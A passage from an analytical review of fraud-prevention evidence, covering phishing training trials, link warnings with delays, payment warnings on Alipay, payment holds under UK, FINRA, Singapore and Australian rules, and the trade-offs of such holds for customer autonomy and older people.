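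But the companies trained everyone, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The emails also changed from month to month, and their success rates ranged from zero to 36%. Emails that were easier to spot could produce the same improvement. Most staff were also on holiday in July and August, when they probably read fewer emails.

Interactive lessons produced the most promising result at UC San Diego Health. Among people who received one, those who completed a lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later phishing test than those who didn't. This may be because conscientious people are more likely both to finish lessons and to avoid phishing, but people who completed static lessons showed no similar advantage. Requiring more lessons might not help, since the odds of failing rose by 18.5% with each additional static lesson completed. That increase may be because only people who keep clicking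 on phishing links can complete several lessons.

Training could also protect an organisation if it made people report phishing sooner or more often, even if just as many people clicked. In the study by Rozema and Davis, half of the reports arrived within 21 minutes. Of the 17 emails that received both clicks and reports, nine had a report before the first click. A security team that acted on the first report could remove such an email before anyone clicked.

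The evidence that training increases reporting is weak, though. In that trial, 9.7% of trained employees reported the email, compared with 8.9% of untrained ones, a difference that could be due to chance. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), a poster by the same researchers, reports that interactive training increased reporting by 37%, and its abstract describes a sample of about 4,000. In the trial of 12,511 people, interactive training increased reporting by only about 11%, from 8.9% to 9.9%. Hydari and colleagues found that clicking and then receiving a lesson raised the chance of reporting the next email by about 0.8 percentage points.

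CREST's *phishing your staff* concludes that simulated phishing has training benefits, but that some kinds can harm people's wellbeing and that fear of punishment can stop people from reporting real incidents. An employer that punishes staff for clicking might therefore lose the early reports that would protect other staff.

### Does a forced pause help?

A warning at the moment of decision doesn't depend on people remembering a lesson. In Petelka, Berens and colleagues' *Restricting the Link*, 1,320 people checked whether the links in 15 emails worked, three of which contained phishing links, without knowing the study was about phishing. When they moved the mouse over a phishing link, most participants saw a warning that it might be dangerous, along with its real address.

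Some people could click immediately, while others had to wait two, three, four or five seconds. Half of those who saw warnings also had to click the address inside the warning, because the link in the email no longer worked. The researchers call this "focused attention".

People who saw no warning clicked on 87.5% of the phishing links, compared with 43.9% for those who saw any kind of warning. Among people who saw a warning, the click rate was 42.2% with a delay and 50.5% without one. These averages combine people who could use the link in the email with people who couldn't. Working backwards from the published averages gives approximate rates for each combination:

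| | Link in the email works | Only the link in the warning works |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 58% | 42% |
| Delay of 2–5 seconds | 47% | 37% |

The paper gives 42.1% for the plain warning with no delay, but that doesn't fit its other figures and probably belongs to the version with focused attention. If so, the delay lowered clicking by about 12 percentage points on a plain warning and by five when people also had to click inside the warning.

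The warning also appeared by mistake on one genuine link. People who faced a delay clicked it 41.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as they clicked the phishing links. If avoiding a link counts as flagging it, their d′ was about zero. The comparison is rough because the genuine link always came after the three phishing links. But people who saw no warnings couldn't tell the difference either, and clicked about 85% of the main links in genuine emails. The warnings seem to have worked by getting people to obey them rather than by improving their judgment of links.

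This is a reason to doubt that the pause counteracts time pressure. If people click because they don't have time to check, a pause should help them avoid phishing links and still use genuine ones. A longer pause should also help more, but the main test found no significant difference between two and five seconds, though a follow-up analysis gave weak evidence that five seconds worked better. The delay added only about a quarter of a second to the time people spent with the mouse over each phishing link, so many probably gave up on the link rather than checking its address.

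However, the experiment didn't test the pause on people in a hurry. Participants had no deadline, and 59% said they had clicked on links because they felt safe in a research study. A pause of a few seconds might help more when someone is rushing through an inbox, or not at all when someone is terrified of losing their savings. The pause also misled two participants, who thought the software was checking the link during the delay and that the link was safe once they could click.

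### Warnings and lessons for consumers

Wen and colleagues tested warnings on real payments through Alipay, a Chinese payment service. For two months, people whose payments looked suspicious saw one of three warnings, assigned at random. The existing warning told them to beware of fraud and listed some common scams. One new warning said the payment was very likely fraudulent and the money would be hard to recover. The other said "You may be scammed", described particular tricks and told people to verify the order on the official platform before paying.

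| Warning | Frauds per 10,000 warnings | Safe payments that went ahead per 10,000 warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | 24 | 9,458 |
| This payment is probably fraudulent | 13 | 9,036 |
| You may be scammed, and how to check | 17 | 9,086 |

The paper gives the fraud rates as 0.24, 0.13 and 0.17 without a unit, but its statistical tests make sense only if these are percentages. The first new warning therefore prevented about 11 more frauds per 10,000 warnings than the existing one, a reduction of 46%. It also stopped about 420 more safe payments, or 38 for each extra fraud prevented. That may be worthwhile if people can check those payments and make them later. The study compared the warnings only with one another, so it doesn't show how much a warning helps compared with none.

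The researchers' interviews with 17 victims help explain why many warnings fail. Nine had seen a warning while paying, and six had skipped it. Some assumed it was a general notice or a software error, because they didn't think they were dealing with a scammer. Two victims asked the scammer about the warning. An AI scam agent could answer such questions from many victims at once, though the study didn't involve AI.

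Warnings can help even people who have already lost money to fraud. Scheibe, Notthoff and colleagues (2014), in *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, warned past victims about either the scam they would later be tested with or a different one. Two or four weeks later, a former telemarketer tried the test scam on them. Both warnings made people less likely to accept the offer outright. The warning about the same scam led more people to refuse firmly, but its effect faded over time, unlike that of the other warning.

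The warning about a different scam had a lasting effect, which is encouraging because nobody can predict which scam a person will meet next. But a mock scam can't show whether the warning also made people suspicious of honest callers. Four weeks is also a short time for someone who may receive scam calls for years.

*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2022) found that brief online lessons also made people less susceptible to fraudulent investment offers. The effect lasted at least three months when people received a reminder, but may not have lasted that long without one. These were online experiments in which nobody risked savings or talked to a persuasive seller. Both studies need independent replication, preferably with honest offers included for comparison.

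### Should people treat urgency as a warning sign?

The workplace trials offer only indirect evidence on this advice. Their lessons covered several signs of phishing, so the effect of the part about urgency is unknown. At UC San Diego Health, lessons that explained the warning signs in the actual email worked about as well as generic ones. In the university data, the tendency to click again was stronger after urgent emails than after others, even though everyone who clicked saw a lesson.

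Many people may already distrust the most familiar kinds of urgent email. Both of the fake account warnings at UC San Diego Health caught less than 2% of recipients, while the emails about the dress code and vacation policy caught about 30%. In the European companies, a warning about an unusual sign-in caught 2.9%, compared with 10.8% for a request to update personal information. Tóth and colleagues cite work by De Bona and Paci in which urgency and authority seemed less effective, perhaps because people had grown used to them. The emails differed in much more than urgency. Still, these results suggest that more advice about urgent account warnings would leave people exposed to messages that look routine.

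The workplace trials counted only responses to fake emails, so they also can't show how the advice affects trust in genuine urgent messages. The false warning in the link experiment and the abandoned payments on Alipay show that protection can make people avoid safe actions too, but neither study varied urgency. A proper test would teach one group to distrust deadlines, then give everyone genuine and fraudulent messages, with urgent and non-urgent versions of each. Comparing d′ between the groups would show whether the advice had made people better at telling genuine messages from fraudulent ones or only more suspicious.

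Someone who ignored every urgent message would miss many genuine ones, because most messages are genuine. For example, if 60% of 100 scams and 15% of 9,900 genuine messages contained a deadline, ignoring every message with a deadline would avoid 60 scams but miss 1,485 genuine messages.

Treating urgency as a reason to check would be safer than treating it as proof of fraud. The woman with the bank alert could call the number on the back of her card, which would let her act on a real alert without having to judge how the message sounds. But she would have to hang up on a caller who is telling her that her money is disappearing. Checking also wouldn't protect romance-baiting victims, because their test withdrawals often succeed.

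## Do payment delays and bank checks prevent losses?

Payment delays and bank checks probably prevent some losses, but nobody has isolated the effect of a delay. The best study with a comparison group covers US laws that combined holds with calls to a trusted contact, and its results may reflect theft by relatives and carers more than scams by strangers. In Britain, scam losses fell after banks had to start repaying victims, but a new power to delay payments took effect the same month.

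If urgency works by leaving people no time to think or check, a bank can give them that time by delaying the payment, even if they are completely deceived. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, proposes a "speed bump" for suspicious transactions partly for this reason. Its *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) cites the FBI's advice to "Take A Beat" and research suggesting that strong emotion makes people more susceptible. But FINRA also wants firms to use the delay to talk to customers away from the scammer and explain the suspected fraud, so any benefit might come from that conversation rather than the wait.

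### Five ways to interrupt a payment

Suppose the caller has persuaded the woman who received the fake bank alert to move $9,000 into a "safe" account. Her real bank has several chances to stop her.

A bank can first check the payee's name. Britain's Confirmation of Payee compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. If a caller has told the customer that the account is in her own name, a mismatch should alarm her. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, note that name checks help against some impostors who supply their own bank details. They don't help someone who already expects to pay the name that appears, as a person investing through a fake platform might.

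The bank could limit how much she can send to a new payee, perhaps for the first day, without having to judge whether she was being scammed. A $1,000 limit would save $8,000 if she discovered the fraud before the limit expired. It would also inconvenience everyone paying a builder for the first time. None of the evaluations described here tested such a limit separately.

A payment hold is more selective. The bank flags the transfer as suspicious and keeps the money in her account while it makes enquiries.

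During the hold, the bank can call her. If criminals used her login to make the transfer, one call may be enough, because she'll say she didn't make it. If she made it herself, the bank has to change her mind. She is already talking to someone who claims to work in the bank's fraud department, and each caller may warn her about the other.

Finally, the firm can call a trusted contact, someone the customer has named in advance who has no control over her account. The call could reach a calmer friend or relative whom the scammer has kept her from consulting. However, only 42% of US investors in a 2024 survey had named a trusted contact. Among those who hadn't, 81% didn't recall being asked, and 49% said they would be willing to name one.

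### The rules in four countries

| Country | Who acts | Whom the rule covers | Longest delay | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Banks and other payment providers | Payers whom the provider reasonably suspects someone is defrauding | 72 hours beyond the usual deadline | 30 October 2024 |
| US (FINRA Rule 2165) | Brokerage firms | People aged 65 and over, and younger adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their interests | 55 business days, unless an authority extends it | 5 February 2018, amended 17 March 2022 |
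| Singapore | Police, through orders to banks | People who the police reasonably believe will pay a scammer | 30 days, with up to five extensions of 30 days | 1 July 2025 |
| Australia | Banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms | Users of the regulated services | General duty to disrupt scams | Most duties from 31 March 2027 |

In the UK, a bank that receives a payment order on a Monday normally has until the end of Tuesday to get the money to the recipient's bank. A new power lets it wait up to 72 hours more, until the end of Friday, according to an explanatory memorandum from HM Treasury. To use it, the bank must have reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of Tuesday, need more time for enquiries, and delay the payment no longer than necessary, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). Many British transfers arrive almost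 at once, though, so the bank can use the delay only if it becomes suspicious before it sends the money.

In the US, FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults* allows an initial hold of 15 business days. A firm can add ten business days if its internal review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court. The firm must tell the customer and the trusted contact within two business days, unless it can't reach them or suspects them of involvement. The rule protects firms that place holds but doesn't require them to place one.

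In August 2026, FINRA asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve a new Rule 2166, which would allow delays of up to ten business days for customers of any age, up from five in the January draft (FINRA, 2026). *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (Almazora, 2026) reports that firms and advocacy groups wanted more time to investigate and perhaps meet the customer in person. FINRA's filing would also raise the maximum delay for older and vulnerable customers to 145 business days, or 29 weeks.

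Singapore goes furthest by letting police order a stop to a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit for up to 180 days in total. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) describes this as a last resort, after other attempts to convince the person have failed. The order goes to seven major banks by default, and the person can apply to the police for access to money for bills and daily expenses.

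Australia's rules are too new to evaluate. The government designated banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms as the first regulated sectors in May 2026, but ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework* lists 31 March 2027 as the start date for most obligations. Companies will face penalties of up to A$50 million per breach, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026). Under the draft rules, victims would automatically get back verified losses below A$3,000.

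### US states that let advisers pause withdrawals

By the end of 2020, 30 US states let brokers, investment advisers or both delay suspicious withdrawals from older customers' accounts and discuss their concerns with a trusted contact. In *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022) compared changes in states that adopted these laws with changes in states that hadn't yet done so or never did.

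Financial firms' reports of suspected financial exploitation of older people fell by about 14% relative to the average. The drop grew from 9% after one year to 23% after two. Fewer reports don't necessarily mean less fraud, because a firm might clear up a suspicion by calling a trusted contact before anyone files a report. So Carlin and colleagues also checked crimes recorded by the police, comparing victims aged 65 and over with those aged 50 to 64 in the same state. Financial crimes against the older group fell by 3.9% after one year and 7.2% after two, relative to the average.

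This is good evidence that the laws reduced financial exploitation, but weaker evidence that holds stop scams. The drop was mainly in bank reports, most of which concern theft by relatives and carers. A relative with access to the victim's account may give up after learning that her adviser can call someone, but a scammer abroad may never hear of the law. Reports from money transfer companies and similar businesses, which mostly concern overseas scams, didn't fall. But these businesses rarely employ brokers or advisers, so the laws gave them few new powers, and the result doesn't show that holds fail against overseas scams.

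The laws also introduced two powers together: delaying a payment and calling a trusted contact. The head of Alabama's securities division told the researchers that firms resolved nine out of ten cases by reaching a trusted contact, with a delay available if needed. If that is typical, the calls may have prevented more losses than the delays.

Carlin and colleagues also provide a rough test of FINRA Rule 2165. If the rule had already prevented most of the losses that such powers can prevent, state laws adopted after 2018 should have had a smaller effect than earlier ones, but their effect was not significantly smaller. This may be because FINRA's rule covers only brokers, who tend to know their clients less well than advisers do. In the study, the fall in reports was linked to the number of advisers in a county rather than the number of brokers. FINRA concluded from its own review that its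 protections were helpful, but Rule 2165 took effect nationwide, so there was no state without it for comparison.

### Britain after banks had to repay victims

Since October 2024, British payment providers have had to reimburse eligible people up to £85,000 per claim when a scammer tricks them into approving a transfer. The sending and receiving providers split the cost, so both have a reason to stop these payments. They can deduct up to £100 and refuse to reimburse customers who took too little care.

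Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found that authorised push payment (APP) scams cost about 21% less per month in the policies' first year than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 40,000 a month to 35,000, and the share of losses that providers repaid rose from 54% to 65%. Providers' other costs rose by £44–56 million a year, which leaves an estimated net benefit of £17–29 million.

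All providers became subject to the rule at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group. The fall could have other causes:

- The power to delay payments took effect in the same month, and providers were already strengthening their controls for other reasons.
- Scammers may have moved to payments that the scheme doesn't cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges.
- Frontier Economics collected its data in December 2025. Victims had had at least two years to report scams from 2023, but only a few months for some of the later ones. Slow frauds such as fake investments would be the most likely to be missing.

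Fraud fell most at the providers that had the highest fraud rates before the policy. Frontier Economics sees this as a sign that the policy worked, because those providers had the most room to improve. But a provider with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved anyway. On the other hand, Frontier Economics expects that fraud would have grown without the policy, partly because of AI. If so, the true benefit is larger than £73 million.

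Reimbursement can also help victims without preventing any fraud. Of the estimated £73 million annual gain to consumers, £39 million came from higher repayment rates and £34 million from avoided losses that providers wouldn't previously have repaid. The share of losses repaid ranged from 21% to 94% across providers, partly because of differences in record-keeping. The scheme generally excludes transfers between a person's own accounts, so someone could lose protection if a scammer tells them to move savings through a second account.

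### Warnings and buttons in a banking app

Akesson and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on what a bank could show customers before they pay. The 8,958 people who completed it used an imitation banking app to handle three payment requests for a kitchen renovation, a second-hand laptop and overdue tax. One of the requests was fraudulent. Participants had an incentive to make the genuine payments and avoid the fraudulent one.

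An app with warnings that stressed the possible loss and appealed to social norms reduced the share of people who fell for the fraud by 18%, compared with a typical banking app. An app that showed warnings mainly on risky payments and had prominent buttons to cancel or postpone reduced it by 81%. If 30 in 100 people would otherwise have paid, about 25 would still pay with the first app and six with the second. When the fraud came in the third payment, the first app no longer made a significant difference, while the second worked even better.

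The buttons, which didn't force anyone to wait, may have helped by giving people who already had doubts an easy way out. That wouldn't help someone who felt sure. The app also classified risk more accurately than real banks do. One version correctly labeled every payment as high or low risk, and another gave some false alarms. In the Alipay trial, fewer than 1% of the payments that triggered a warning turned out to be frauds that went through. Participants in the app experiment weren't risking their savings, and no scammer was on the phone telling them which button to press.

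Banks' own totals are much harder to interpret. National Australia Bank said that over two months, customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after seeing its alerts, according to Finextra's *NAB scam warnings help Australians abandon suspect payments*. Some of those payments were probably genuine, and some customers may have paid later another way. Others might have changed their minds without an alert. A busy shopping season would also raise the total. To measure the losses prevented, the bank would have to withhold the alert from a random group of customers and compare their fraud losses with those of customers who saw it.

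A total for held payments would have the same problem. Suppose a bank holds ten scam payments of $10,000 each and reports stopping $100,000 of fraud. If six of the customers send the money when the hold ends, the hold has prevented only $40,000 in losses. None of the evaluations described here tracked how many customers sent the money after a hold.

### When the scammer can wait

A 72-hour hold outlasts a 30-minute deadline. It should help most if the victim is paying out of fear, which tends to fade, or would have checked given more time. It should help less in romance-baiting, where the urgent demands come after weeks of trust-building, because a victim who has trusted someone for two months may well still trust them three days later.

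A payment delay gives the bank time to persuade the victim, but the scammer can use that time too. If the victim stays in touch, the scammer can explain away the bank's concerns and coach the victim to give a false reason for the payment. An AI scam agent could do this with many victims at once.

Singapore passed its law for cases where persuasion fails. Singapore Law Watch's *Police can control bank accounts of scam victims in S'pore* describes people who insist, despite the evidence, that they aren't being scammed. A restriction order doesn't require the victim's consent, so the scammer gains less by coaching the victim. The police still have to find out about the case, and the victim may have money outside the restricted accounts.

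Even long holds can be too short for an investigation. In a 2020 survey of its member firms, FINRA found that 53% had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. Of the firms with such cases, 59% said the cases took 51 to 100 business days on average. These included exploitation by relatives, which may take longer to resolve than a stranger's scam. Still, a firm that places a ten-day hold should probably plan to use it to talk to the customer rather than wait for the authorities.

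### Autonomy, cost and age discrimination

People have a right to spend their own money, even unwisely. FINRA accepts that some investors will think the imposition of a hold outweighs its protection, and that a hold could make them miss an investment or a time-sensitive payment. It says it can't estimate how large these drawbacks would be. Almazora quotes the head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, who objects to "months-long freezes" for customers who have done nothing wrong.

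Defenders of delays usually reply that a short delay leaves the final decision with the customer, while a transfer to a scammer often cannot be reversed. This argument is strong for a delay of three or ten days but much weaker for one of 29 weeks. FINRA's proposed safeguards for the longer holds include repeated contact with the authorities and a continuing reasonable belief that exploitation is taking place. In Singapore, people can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the order stays in force during the appeal and the Commissioner's decision is final.

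PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, argues that US rules should explicitly require firms to delay payments or take other protective steps when they suspect fraud. An optional rule lets a firm avoid annoying a customer by doing nothing. But a requirement might lead firms to hold too many payments, particularly if they are penalized only for the frauds they miss.

The harm holds do depends mostly on how many genuine payments they delay. If Alipay had imposed a three-day hold on every payment that went through after its existing warning, it would have delayed about 390 genuine payments for each fraud it had a chance to stop. A bank would need much stronger grounds for suspicion to justify a hold. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had added friction to some British payments, but found limited evidence of serious wider harm.

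Rule 2165 also raises a question of age discrimination, because it covers every customer aged 65 or over, however capable, but younger adults only if they seem to have an impairment. FINRA replies that older investors often live on fixed incomes and can't earn back what they lose. This is a better argument than saying that older people are easier to fool, because the evidence for that is mixed, while their larger losses are well documented. The proposed Rule 2166 would cover all ages, but only for ten business days. A healthy 66-year-old could therefore face a hold more than 14 times as long as a healthy 64-year-old could. FINRA justifies the difference partly on the grounds that older people have dedicated protection agencies, which need time to investigate.
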